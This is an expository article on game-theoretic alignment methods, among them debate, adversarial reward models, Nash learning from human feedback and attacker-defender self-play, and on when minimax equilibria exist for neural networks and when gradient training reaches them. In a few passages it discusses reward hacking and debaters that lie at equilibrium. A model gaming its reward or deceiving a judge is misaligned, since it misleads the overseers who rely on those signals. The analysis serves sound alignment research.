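# Two-player game formulations of AI alignment and when their equilibria are meaningful

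## The games, and what it means to solve one

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Several alignment methods train a language model in a two-player game, where it earns reward at the expense of an opponent. The opponent may be a rival debater, the reward model that grades it, another copy of the same model, or an attacker that writes hostile prompts. Developers justify these methods by arguing that the model is honest, preferred, or safe at the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. How well this argument applies to the trained network depends on how closely the network's strategy matches the equilibrium strategy.

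All four methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model; in the variant with AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, describe the main weakness. Preference data are limited, so the reward model overrates some bad responses, and a policy that searches hard for high scores learns to produce them. Researchers call this reward hacking. (A *policy* is a model's rule for choosing outputs: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses.)

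### Matching pennies

A two-player game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a rule that assigns each player a number, its *payoff*, for every pair of strategies. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff. In a *zero-sum* game the two payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *constant-sum* game they add up to some other fixed number. Subtracting half of that number from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

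Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players, Even and Odd, each show one side of a coin at the same time. Even wins if the sides match, and Odd wins if they differ. Each cell below gives Even's payoff followed by Odd's.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A *pure strategy* picks one action for certain, and a *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most against a fixed opponent. Suppose both players show heads. Odd's best response is to switch to tails. Even then does better by switching to tails too, after which Odd switches back to heads and Even follows, returning the players to where they started. No cell of the table is stable. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns that, as a result, a learning algorithm that can only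 represent deterministic policies will repeat this cycle throughout training, and that a flat learning curve may hide it.

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Suppose Even shows heads with probability p. Odd then earns 1 − 2p on average from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. Unless p is one half, one choice earns more, so Odd should always make it, and Even would then do better by always matching it. If p is one half, Odd earns zero either way and has no reason to change strategy. The same calculation holds with the players swapped. The game therefore has only one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and in it both players show heads half the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

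In a finite zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees this. The value of matching pennies is zero. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value on average against any opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so pairing Even's strategy from one equilibrium with Odd's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. It therefore makes sense to ask whether one model, taken alone, plays an equilibrium strategy.

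When the payoffs don't sum to a constant, equilibria can differ in value, and players who each follow a different equilibrium may not end up at one. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a couple choosing between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and if both go to the football match, these payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria, and there is a third, mixed equilibrium that gives each partner an expected payoff of only two thirds. If one partner plays the opera equilibrium and the other plays the football equilibrium, they go to different places and both get zero. Alignment games can stop being constant-sum when developers add rewards for one player alone, such as a bonus for an attacker that keeps to the required output format.

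### How far from equilibrium

Real players are rarely exactly at equilibrium, and *exploitability* measures how far a strategy is from it. A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the strategy's payoff against a best-responding opponent.

If Even shows heads 60% of the time, Odd's best response is to show tails every time, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 per round. Even's worst-case payoff is therefore −0.2, which is 0.2 below the game's value of 0, so Even's exploitability is 0.2. In general, a player who shows heads with probability p has exploitability |2p − 1|, which ranges from 0 when p = 1/2 to 1 when the player always shows the same side.

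The flaw does not show up against every opponent. Against an Odd who mixes evenly, the 60% player breaks even. Against an Odd who also favours heads 60% of the time, the coins match in 52% of rounds and Even makes an average profit of 0.04 per round. Only an opponent who looks for the weakness reveals it, and in large games that search is hard. Computing an exact best response is intractable in games the size of Go or no-limit poker, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, and language games are no smaller.

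An *approximate equilibrium*, or ε-equilibrium, is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Exploitability is a property of a single strategy, so it can differ from ε, which describes a pair. If Even shows heads 60% of the time and Odd shows heads and tails equally often, Odd could gain 0.2 per round by always showing tails and Even could gain nothing, so the pair is a 0.2-equilibrium. If Odd always shows tails instead, Even loses 0.2 per round and could earn 1 by always showing tails too. That possible gain of 1.2 puts the pair far from equilibrium, even though Even's strategy is exactly as exploitable as before. Definitions of exploitability also vary. Timbers and colleagues use the term for the average of the two players' possible gains, which is 0.1 for the first pair.

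### Moving first, and not needing to care

So far the players have chosen at the same time, but in many training set-ups they choose one after the other. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating how the other, the follower, will respond. The follower sees the commitment and plays a best response.

The outcome depends heavily on what the leader commits to. Whichever of Even and Odd must put the coin on the table first loses every round. But if that player only has to announce a probability and then toss the coin in secret, announcing one half is safe and the order no longer matters. Outside zero-sum games, committing first can be an advantage. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader earns 3.5 by committing to an even mixture, compared with 2 at the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

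Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that most adversarial methods in machine learning are sequential in this sense. When engineers train an image classifier to withstand tampering, the classifier is set first, and the attacker then chooses the noise that most degrades its performance. With the payoff functions that neural networks produce, swapping the order of moves generally changes the solution. Garrido-Merchán treats ordinary RLHF as sequential too, with the designer who fixes the reward model as the leader and the policy as the follower. On this reading, reward hacking is the policy's best response to a badly chosen reward model.

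The order of moves within a round is separate from the order in which the players commit to strategies. The attacker writes its prompt before the defender answers, but the defender's strategy is a policy that specifies a response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A Nash equilibrium requires this policy to be optimal only on average over the prompts the attacker actually sends, so its responses to other prompts can be suboptimal. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter concept, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires a best response to each possible prompt.

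The strongest solution concept is the *dominant strategy*, which does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. Matching pennies has no dominant strategy, but the prisoner's dilemma does. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whichever choice the other makes, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, so a claim that it is good needs a separate proof.

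Debate shows why the choice of solution concept matters. Under the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), correct answering is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Every dishonest strategy of the leading debater has some reply that defeats it, but the right reply depends on the strategy, possibly in a complicated way. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give rules for the same class of problems under which honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest debater then doesn't need to model its opponent, so Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable.

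### The four alignment games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the oldest of the four games. Two agents receive a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or a model that predicts a person's verdict, decides which agent gave the most true, useful information, and each agent maximises its probability of winning. The hope that the equilibria will be truthful rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

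Xu and colleagues turn the reward model into a player. The policy maximizes its score margin over a fixed reference policy, and the reward model minimizes that margin. With that objective alone, the reward model would give everything low scores, so it is also penalized for mispredicting the human comparisons in the dataset. The resulting reward model is deliberately pessimistic. Xu and colleagues argue that a policy can then maximize this model's score greedily without reward hacking and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

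*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops the single score. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first policy's response. The first policy's payoff is that probability, and the second's is one minus it. The game is constant-sum and symmetric, so its value is one half, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

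In attacker-defender training, one player rewrites seed requests into prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the other responds. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles, while Wen and colleagues train two separate models.

| Game | Players | Who sets the payoff | Who moves first | Property claimed at equilibrium |
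|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters, often copies of one model | A human judge, or a model of one | Both state answers, then they alternate | Both debaters tell the truth |
| Reward model against policy | A policy and the reward model that scores it | The reward model, tied to human comparisons | The reward model, in Xu and colleagues' version | A high score no longer comes from reward hacking |
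| Self-play on preferences | Two policies, often copies of one model | A model of human preferences | Neither | No other policy's responses are preferred more than half the time |
| Attacker and defender | A prompt writer and a responder | A reward model or safety classifier | The attacker | The defender answers every prompt safely |

In every row, the payoff depends only on the verdict of a judge, human or machine. "Safe" in the last row means that the classifier labels the response safe. A judge with a blind spot still defines a valid game with a valid equilibrium, but that equilibrium reflects the blind spot.

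### Four questions

Proponents have openly stated the conditions these methods need to work. Irving and colleagues hoped that all Nash equilibria of debate would be truthful, and that some form of gradient descent would find approximate equilibria and stay near them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets similar conditions: honesty must be each debater's best response at the global equilibrium, and debaters with realistic computing power must be able to reach that equilibrium during training. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks which solution concepts, if any, suit AI agents and how far safety proposals depend on the choice.

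1. Does an equilibrium exist among the strategies the networks can represent? Nash's theorem lets players mix freely. Take that freedom away and matching pennies has no equilibrium. A network of fixed size can express many policies but not all of them, and nothing in the theorem promises that the equilibrium is among those it can.

2. Does every equilibrium have the claimed property? Finding one honest equilibrium is not enough if training might settle on another. Imagine a debate judge who ignores the arguments and tosses a coin. No debater can gain by changing anything, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including a pair of liars.

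3. Does training reach one? Players who keep best-responding in matching pennies circle for ever. Over a full lap each has shown heads half the time, so the average of their play looks like the equilibrium, but at every single moment each is playing a pure strategy that the other can beat. Developers usually release the last model, not the average.

4. Does the property survive approximation? In an ε-equilibrium a player may do anything that costs it no more than ε. If lying lowers a debater's chance of winning by only one percentage point, a habitual liar can sit comfortably inside a 0.01-equilibrium. How much honesty is left then depends on how heavily the judge's verdicts punish each lie.

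## When minimax theorems hold for neural networks

In a game between two neural networks, each player has a continuum of possible weight settings, and ordinary training gives each player a single setting. Nash's theorem for finite games therefore doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, so this has to be shown separately.

Let f(x, y) be a zero-sum payoff that player X tries to minimize and player Y tries to maximize. If X commits first and Y replies, the best X can do is the *min-max*, the smallest value, over all x, of the largest payoff Y can then reach. If Y commits first, the result is the *max-min*. Replying is never worse than committing, so the max-min is at most the min-max. If an equilibrium (x\*, y\*) exists, the two are equal, because X can keep the payoff at or below f(x\*, y\*) by playing x\*, and Y can keep it at or above f(x\*, y\*) by playing y\*, so min-max ≤ f(x\*,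 y\*) ≤ max-min. Any gap between them therefore rules out an equilibrium. For example, matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, since its max-min is −1 and its min-max is 1.

### The classical theorems

By von Neumann's theorem, max-min equals min-max in finite games with mixed strategies. The theorem applies because the mixed strategies over n actions form a simplex (a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three) and the expected payoff is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's stay fixed.

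*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) replaced these conditions with much weaker ones. Both strategy sets must be *convex*, so that any weighted average of two strategies is also a strategy, and at least one must be *compact*, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded. The payoff must be quasi-concave in the maximiser's strategy, meaning that against any fixed opponent, the strategies that earn at least a given amount form a convex set. It must be quasi-convex in the minimiser's strategy, meaning that the strategies that hold the payoff to at most a given amount form a convex set. The payoff must also be upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's strategy, which rules out a sudden drop at the limit of a sequence of strategies, and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's, which rules out a sudden rise.

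A small game shows that the condition on jumps matters. X and Y each pick a number from 0 to 1, and X tries to minimize the payoff while Y tries to maximize it. The payoff is 0 if Y's number is below one half and X picks exactly 0, or if Y's number is one half or more and X picks exactly 1. Otherwise it is 1. If X moves second, X can always get 0, and if Y moves second, Y can always get 1. The game meets all of Sion's other conditions, so the jump at one half is enough to make the payoff depend on who moves second.

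Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if every player's set of pure strategies is compact and the payoffs are continuous. The theorem doesn't restrict the payoff's shape beyond continuity, and it allows a mixed strategy to spread probability over infinitely many pure strategies. It also covers games that are not zero-sum.

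For a neural network, a pure strategy is a setting of all its weights. If developers cap the size of the weights, the set of settings is convex and compact. The payoff is also continuous for a language model that samples its text, because its token probabilities, and therefore its chance of winning, vary smoothly with its weights. This holds even when the judge declares only a win or a loss. (If the model always outputs its most likely token, its chance of winning can jump.) But networks violate Sion's condition on the payoff's shape, because with one network fixed, the payoff has many peaks and valleys as a function of the other's weights. Sion's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an equilibrium between a single pair of networks. Glicksberg's theorem still applies, but its equilibrium may consist of two probability distributions over weight settings. To play such a distribution, a developer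 would have to keep a population of networks and draw one at random for each game.

### A smooth payoff with no equilibrium

Jin and colleagues give a simple payoff, f(x, y) = sin(x + y), whose min-max and max-min differ. Player X picks x to minimize the payoff and player Y picks y to maximize it, both from 0 to 2π. If X picks first, Y can always make x + y equal π/2 or 5π/2, which makes the payoff 1, so the min-max is 1. If Y picks first, X can always make the sum 3π/2 or 7π/2, which makes the payoff −1, so the max-min is −1 and the gap between the two values covers the payoff's whole range.

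If x and y can be any real numbers, the game also has no local equilibrium, meaning a point where neither player can do better by making a small change. The payoff at such a point would have zero slope in both x and y, so x + y would be at a peak or a trough of the sine wave. But X could lower the payoff from a peak by moving slightly either way, and Y could raise it from a trough in the same way.

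Randomising helps, as Glicksberg's theorem guarantees. If X picks 0 or π with equal probability, the expected payoff is the average of sin(y) and sin(y + π), which is zero for every y. Y can do the same, so the game's value is 0 and each player needs to mix only two numbers.

Jin and colleagues show that a sequential game with a continuous payoff on compact sets always has a Stackelberg equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning without randomising, although finding one is NP-hard in general. In the sine game, this guarantee doesn't help the leader, because every x leads to a payoff of 1, the worst X can get, so every x counts as optimal.

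### From weights to policies

A payoff that has many peaks as a function of a network's weights can still be linear in the behaviour those weights produce. Suppose Even, in matching pennies, is a network with a single weight w that shows heads with probability p = (1 + sin w)/2, and Odd is a network with a single weight v that shows heads with probability q = (1 + sin v)/2. Even's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which equals sin w · sin v. For a fixed v with sin v ≠ 0, this is a wave in w with infinitely many peaks, but a straight line in p. Since each weight can produce every probability from 0 to 1, the networks are playing ordinary matching pennies, and w = v = 0 is an equilibrium in which both show heads half the time.

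Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, build their result on this distinction. They assume that the weights affect the payoff only through the model they define, and that the payoff is concave in the maximiser's model and convex in the minimiser's. These conditions involve averages of models. The average of two functions, such as classifiers, returns the mean of their outputs on every input, while the average of two probability distributions, such as policies, samples from each with probability one half. Averaging the two models' weights generally gives a different model.

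Their main example is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. A generator network turns random noise into images, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. In the Wasserstein GAN, the payoff is the discriminator's average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones. This payoff is linear in the discriminator's scores and in the generator's distribution, even if it is a complicated function of either network's weights.

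Besides the right payoff, a minimax theorem needs a convex set of models. Suppose the two coin-showing networks can show heads only with probability at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. If Even commits first, its best choice is 0.2 or 0.8, and Odd replies by always showing the side Even is less likely to show, which gives Even −0.6. If Odd commits first, Even gets 0.6. There is therefore no equilibrium, even though the payoff is still bilinear in the probabilities. Giving each player a population of two such networks, one at 0.2 and one at 0.8, would restore the equilibrium, because each player could then show heads half the time.

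### One wide network in place of a population

Gidel and colleagues ask when a single network can stand in for such a population. Their proof has three steps.

1. **Equilibrium in the convex hull.** Each player may use any average or mixture of the models its networks can represent. This enlarged set, the *convex hull*, is convex by construction. If the original set of models is compact, the hull's closure is as well, under mild conditions, and Sion's theorem gives the game a value. In the restricted coin game, the hull contains every probability from 0 to 1. The value belongs to a particular size of network, and larger networks could have a different one.

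2. **A finite mixture.** The equilibrium mixture may contain infinitely many networks. If the payoff is bilinear in the models, a player can come within ε of the value by mixing K networks with equal weight, where K is at most (4D²d/ε²) · ln(4LR√d/ε). Here D is the most that the player can change the payoff by switching its own weights, d is the number of weights in the opposing network, and R limits their size. L is the payoff's Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the payoff changes as the weights change.

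3. **A single wider network.** To average K functions, place the K networks side by side and divide the last layer of each by K. The result is exact, works with any type of unit, and uses K times as many weights. Mixing distributions is harder, since the wide network has to select one component each time instead of blending them. Gidel and colleagues feed it a random number between 0 and 1, cut that range into K equal intervals, and let each interval activate one component. A continuous network can't switch instantly, so steep ramps join the intervals and introduce a small error.

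The bound in step 2 comes from a sampling argument. If K networks are drawn at random from the equilibrium mixture, their average payoff against any one fixed opponent is probably close to that of the full mixture, and the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as K grows. There are infinitely many opponents, but because similar weights give similar payoffs, a finite grid of opponents can represent them all. Once K is large enough for the error probabilities across the grid to sum to less than one, at least one sample must come close to the mixture's payoff against every opponent. The required K grows with the logarithm of the grid's size, which is exponential in d, so the bound contains a factor of d.

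That factor makes the bound very large. For a payoff between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1, an opponent with a million weights and LR equal to 1, the bound is about four billion networks. This is a worst case, and Gidel and colleagues expect far smaller mixtures to be enough in practice. The coin game needed a mixture of two. In a GAN, a single discriminator is enough if it can give every image the same score.

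Together, the steps prove that for any ε, a single pair of networks with p weights each has settings w\* and θ\* that form an approximate equilibrium against smaller networks, meaning those with about (ε/2D) · √(p / ln(4LR√p/ε)) weights. The highest payoff a smaller maximiser can get against θ\* is at most ε above the lowest payoff to which a smaller minimiser can hold w\*. When a player's model is a distribution, the bound has a further error term that shrinks as R grows.

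For a network with a billion weights, a payoff between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, this formula allows opponents with about 420 weights if LR is 1, and about 300 if LR is a million. To cover opponents twice as large, the network must be roughly four times as large. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the same network may hold up against much larger opponents, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. In alignment games the opponent is often a copy of the model itself, which is far larger than the opponents the proof covers.

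The other assumptions matter to different degrees:

- The payoff must be bilinear in the models. The Wasserstein GAN qualifies, but the original GAN does not, because its payoff contains logarithms of the discriminator's output.
- The payoff must be Lipschitz. Constants for deep networks can be enormous, although L enters the formula only through a logarithm.
- When a model is a distribution, its random input must be one-dimensional and its units must be ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gidel and colleagues think an extension to more dimensions is possible but very challenging.
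- If ε√p is below 1, the guarantee is empty. For an ε of 0.01 this excludes networks with fewer than 10,000 weights, so it is no obstacle for modern language models.

Gidel and colleagues tested higher-dimensional input on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide equal armies among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. They trained a single pair of small networks with a 16-dimensional random input on a smoothed version with three battlefields. Across 40 runs, the networks moved away from easily beaten allocations, such as an even split or everything on one field, and a computed best response gained less against them. The best response came from a gradient search, which can miss stronger replies. The experiment shows that the dimension limit isn't always a barrier, but the game is too small to show much about large networks.

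### Populations of weights, and GANs without equilibria

In earlier work, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) let each player choose a population of networks, described by a probability distribution over weight settings. The payoff is then bilinear in the two distributions, whatever the networks compute. Their paper, *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, shows that a finite number of generators is enough for an approximate equilibrium. This number grows slightly faster than p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a network and ε is the approximation error. In this equilibrium, the discriminator outputs one half for every image. The proof assumes that a generator can concentrate its output near any chosen image.

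Arora and colleagues also combined the population into one network, using a selector that picks a component at random and switches off the rest. The combined network is one layer deeper and has on the order of p² weights. This construction needs a purpose-built architecture, whereas Gidel and colleagues' theorem covers standard fully connected networks. Arora and colleagues left open whether structured designs such as convolutional networks have pure equilibria. They also warned that training may not find an equilibrium even when one exists.

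In practice, memory limited the mixtures to about five components. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a mixture of five generators and five discriminators reached an inception score (an automatic measure of image quality and variety) of 7.72, compared with 11.24 for real photographs. A single pair scored 7.16, and one with five times as many weights scored 7.34, so the mixture's gain did not come from size alone.

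An equilibrium in which the generator "wins" can still be a poor one if the discriminator is too limited to detect the generator's failures. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with p weights can't distinguish the full range of real images from a fixed collection of roughly p/ε² of them by more than a margin of ε. A generator that has memorised such a collection therefore leaves the discriminator almost nothing to gain.

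Without a population, an equilibrium may not exist. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves this for several common types of GAN when the generator can't reproduce the data. One example is a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN whose data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise, u is a shift and w is between −1 and 1. The discriminator assigns a score D(x) to each number x, and the slope of D must also stay between −1 and 1.

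If the generator has to commit first, its best choice is w = 1 and u = 0, which centres its output on the data and spreads it as widely as possible. Real data still lie further from zero on average, so the discriminator's best reply is D(x) = |x|. But against that fixed score, the generator does better by shifting all its output far to one side, where the scores are higher. Any equilibrium would have to consist of these two strategies, so the game has no equilibrium.

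Failure to match the data doesn't always have this effect. In the reverse case, the data have standard deviation 0.5 and the generator's w must be at least 1 in size. The discriminator rewards numbers close to zero, with D(x) = −|x|, and the generator's best reply is to keep its output centred at zero and as narrow as the limit on w allows. These two strategies form an equilibrium.

A population of generators also solves the problem in the original example. With w fixed at 1 and the shift u drawn from a normal distribution with variance 3, the combined output has variance 4 and matches the data exactly, so the discriminator can do no better than give every sample the same score. However, developers restrict generators partly to keep them from reproducing the training examples, and a population can produce distributions that the restriction prevents any single member from producing.

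Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested directly whether trained GANs reach an equilibrium. They trained three standard types on two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six cases its objective improved quickly while its images deteriorated. The networks had produced good images at a point that was not even a local equilibrium, and the images stayed good only while the discriminator kept training.

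Farnia and Ozdaglar define a *proximal equilibrium* to describe such points. It is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which the discriminator may adjust itself before scoring, with a penalty equal to the squared distance it moves. They prove that the optimal generator in a Wasserstein GAN is always part of such an equilibrium. According to *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), changing the weight on the penalty gives a range of equilibrium concepts, from a Stackelberg equilibrium with no penalty to an ordinary Nash equilibrium as the penalty grows without limit.

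### When even mixing fails

Glicksberg's theorem requires compact strategy sets. Without them, the gap between the minimax and maximin values can be as wide as in the sine game, even with mixed strategies. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each name a positive integer and the larger number wins. Let Bob win ties, and let the payoff be 1 if Bob wins and 0 if Alice does.

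Suppose Alice commits to a mixed strategy, naming 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If Bob names 10, he loses only when Alice's number is above 10, which happens less than once in a thousand games. Bob can do this against any distribution Alice chooses, because her probabilities must add up to one, so there is always a number that she rarely exceeds. The min-max, with Alice committing first, is therefore 1. By the same reasoning, the max-min is 0.

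The game has no useful approximate equilibrium either. If Bob wins with probability v under some pair of strategies, Alice could gain almost v by changing her strategy, and Bob could gain almost 1 − v by changing his. At least one of these gains is about one half or more, so no pair is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.5.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in a large class of games, this is the only way for the minimax theorem to fail. The class consists of zero-sum games with payoffs of 0 or 1 and finite *VC dimension*. To find the VC dimension, look for a set of n actions of one player against which the other player's actions produce all 2ⁿ possible patterns of wins and losses. The largest such n is the dimension. An *infinite triangular subgame* consists of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, … for one player and b₁, b₂, b₃, … for the other such that the payoff of aᵢ against bⱼ is 1 exactly when i ≤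 j. It is a copy of the integer game inside the larger one. ("Subgame" here means the game that remains after removing some actions, which is unrelated to subgame-perfect equilibrium.)

By the theorem, max-min equals min-max in a 0/1 game with finite VC dimension *and in all its subgames* if and only if the game has no infinite triangular subgame. This also holds if the players may mix only finitely many actions at a time.

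The theorem has to mention subgames because giving Bob an extra action that always wins makes the value of the enlarged integer game 1, even though it still contains the original game. The minimax theorem holds whenever the finite triangles in the payoff table have a maximum size. This sufficient condition is simpler but stricter than the full theorem's, which allows finite triangles of every size as long as no infinite one occurs.

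Equality of max-min and min-max doesn't ensure that each player has a strategy that achieves the value. Suppose Bob wins only if he names the same integer as Alice. If Alice chooses uniformly from the integers 1 to N, she wins with probability at least 1 − 1/N. N can be arbitrarily large, so the value to her is 1. But she can't guarantee winning with probability 1, because every distribution gives some integer a positive probability, and Bob can name that integer. The game therefore has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε but no exact equilibrium.

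### What this means for language models

These problems don't arise for language models because their games are finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses. If prompt length and the number of turns are also limited, there are finitely many deterministic policies. Von Neumann's theorem then guarantees a mixed equilibrium for debate, for self-play on preferences, and for any zero-sum attacker-defender game. Nash's theorem guarantees one for attacker-defender games that are not zero-sum.

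The game between a policy and a reward model differs because the reward model chooses real-valued scores. Sion's theorem can apply to this game. If the scores have upper and lower limits, the possible score tables form a convex, compact set. The policy's margin is linear in its response probabilities and linear in the scores, and the usual logistic penalty for mispredicting human comparisons is convex in the scores.

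A limit on length can also create an equilibrium that means very little. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer response. Without a limit, the two policies are playing the integer game, which has no equilibrium. If responses are limited to 1,000 tokens, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but it is one where both policies write exactly 1,000 tokens.

In principle, a mixed equilibrium doesn't require a population of language models, because one model that samples its text can reproduce any mixture. The correct method averages the next-token probabilities of the models in the mixture, weighting each model by the probability it would have given to its side of the text so far. Suppose one model always writes "left left" and another always writes "right right". An even mixture produces each phrase half the time, but averaging token by token without reweighting produces "left right" a quarter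 of the time. With reweighting, all the weight goes to the first model after "left". A system that runs K models side by side and reweights them in this way matches their mixture exactly, so Gidel and colleagues' restriction to one-dimensional input is not a fundamental obstacle here, although the system needs K models' worth of parameters and computation.

It is still unknown whether one network of practical size can represent an equilibrium policy. For a single prompt, the sampling argument is somewhat encouraging. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has N possible responses, an even mixture of about ln(N)/(2ε²) responses comes within ε of the value. If N is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.1, that is about 576,000 responses, a tiny fraction of the total. But the right mixture can differ from prompt to prompt, and the argument does not show that a network could compute it for each one.

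A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so if an equilibrium policy never uses some response, a model that samples from the full distribution can come close to that policy but never reach it. Self-play on a single model adds a stronger constraint. The minimax theorems let each player choose its strategy independently, but when one model plays both attacker and defender, as in Liu and colleagues' method, the same weights determine both strategies. The shared model can reproduce an equilibrium between two separate networks only if it can represent both players' strategies at once.

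## Whether gradient training reaches an equilibrium

Even when a game between two networks has an equilibrium, training may not find it. Developers normally train both networks by *gradient descent-ascent*. At each step, the minimising network moves its weights slightly down the slope of the payoff, and the maximising network moves its own slightly up. For a single network with a fixed loss, small enough steps keep lowering the loss until training settles where the slope is close to zero. With two networks, each network's step also changes the slope for the other, so training may never settle.

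### Two numbers that never settle

In the simplest example, the payoff is f(x, y) = xy. Player X picks x to minimize it, player Y picks y to maximize it, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies is the same game after a change of variables. If Odd shows heads with probability q and Even with probability p, then Even's payoff is xy, where x = 2q − 1 and y = 2p − 1.

The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. With step size η, one step of gradient descent-ascent gives

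x′ = x − ηy
y′ = y + ηx

In the sum of the squares, the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per step, so the distance itself grows about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. The players spiral outwards, completing a lap roughly every 63 steps. In matching pennies, where x and y must stay between −1 and 1, the spiral widens until it reaches those limits, and the players then keep circling. A smaller step slows the spiral but can't reverse it, because 1 + η² is always above 1.

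Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse several fixes. The simplest is to let the players move in turn, so that Y responds to X's new value. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, which for a step of 0.1 keeps the distance within about 5% of its starting value. The players orbit the equilibrium without getting closer, but their average position converges to it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. When the players move simultaneously, even the average diverges.

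The *extragradient* method, which dates from 1976, makes the players themselves converge. Each player first takes a trial step, to x̂ = x − ηy and ŷ = y + ηx. It then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using the slopes at the trial point:

x′ = x − ηŷ = (1 − η²)x − ηy
y′ = y + ηx̂ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

The cross terms cancel again, so each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η², which equals 1 − η² + η⁴. For a step size of 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, and after 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.7% of its initial value.

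The trial step doubles the number of gradient computations, but a variant that reuses the previous step's gradient avoids the extra computation. On CIFAR-10, Gidel and colleagues improved two standard measures of GAN image quality by 4–6% with averaging and extrapolation, a modest gain compared with the difference on xy. The convergence proofs for these methods assume that the payoff is convex for one player and concave for the other, or that it meets a close generalisation of this condition. The payoff as a function of network weights meets neither condition.

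### What a local solution covers

When the payoff lacks this shape, finding a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so most theory aims for a local substitute. At a *local min-max point*, neither player can gain by a small change to its own parameters. Jin and colleagues call this a local Nash equilibrium and propose a looser version for sequential games. At a *sequential* local min-max point, Y can't gain by a small change, and X can't gain by one if Y answers with its best nearby reply.

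The two definitions classify the point x = y = 0 differently for the payoff −x² + 5xy − y². X can lower the payoff by moving slightly in either direction while Y stays put, so the point is not a local min-max point. But if Y copies X's move, the payoff becomes 3x², which is worse for X than staying at zero, so the point is a sequential local min-max point.

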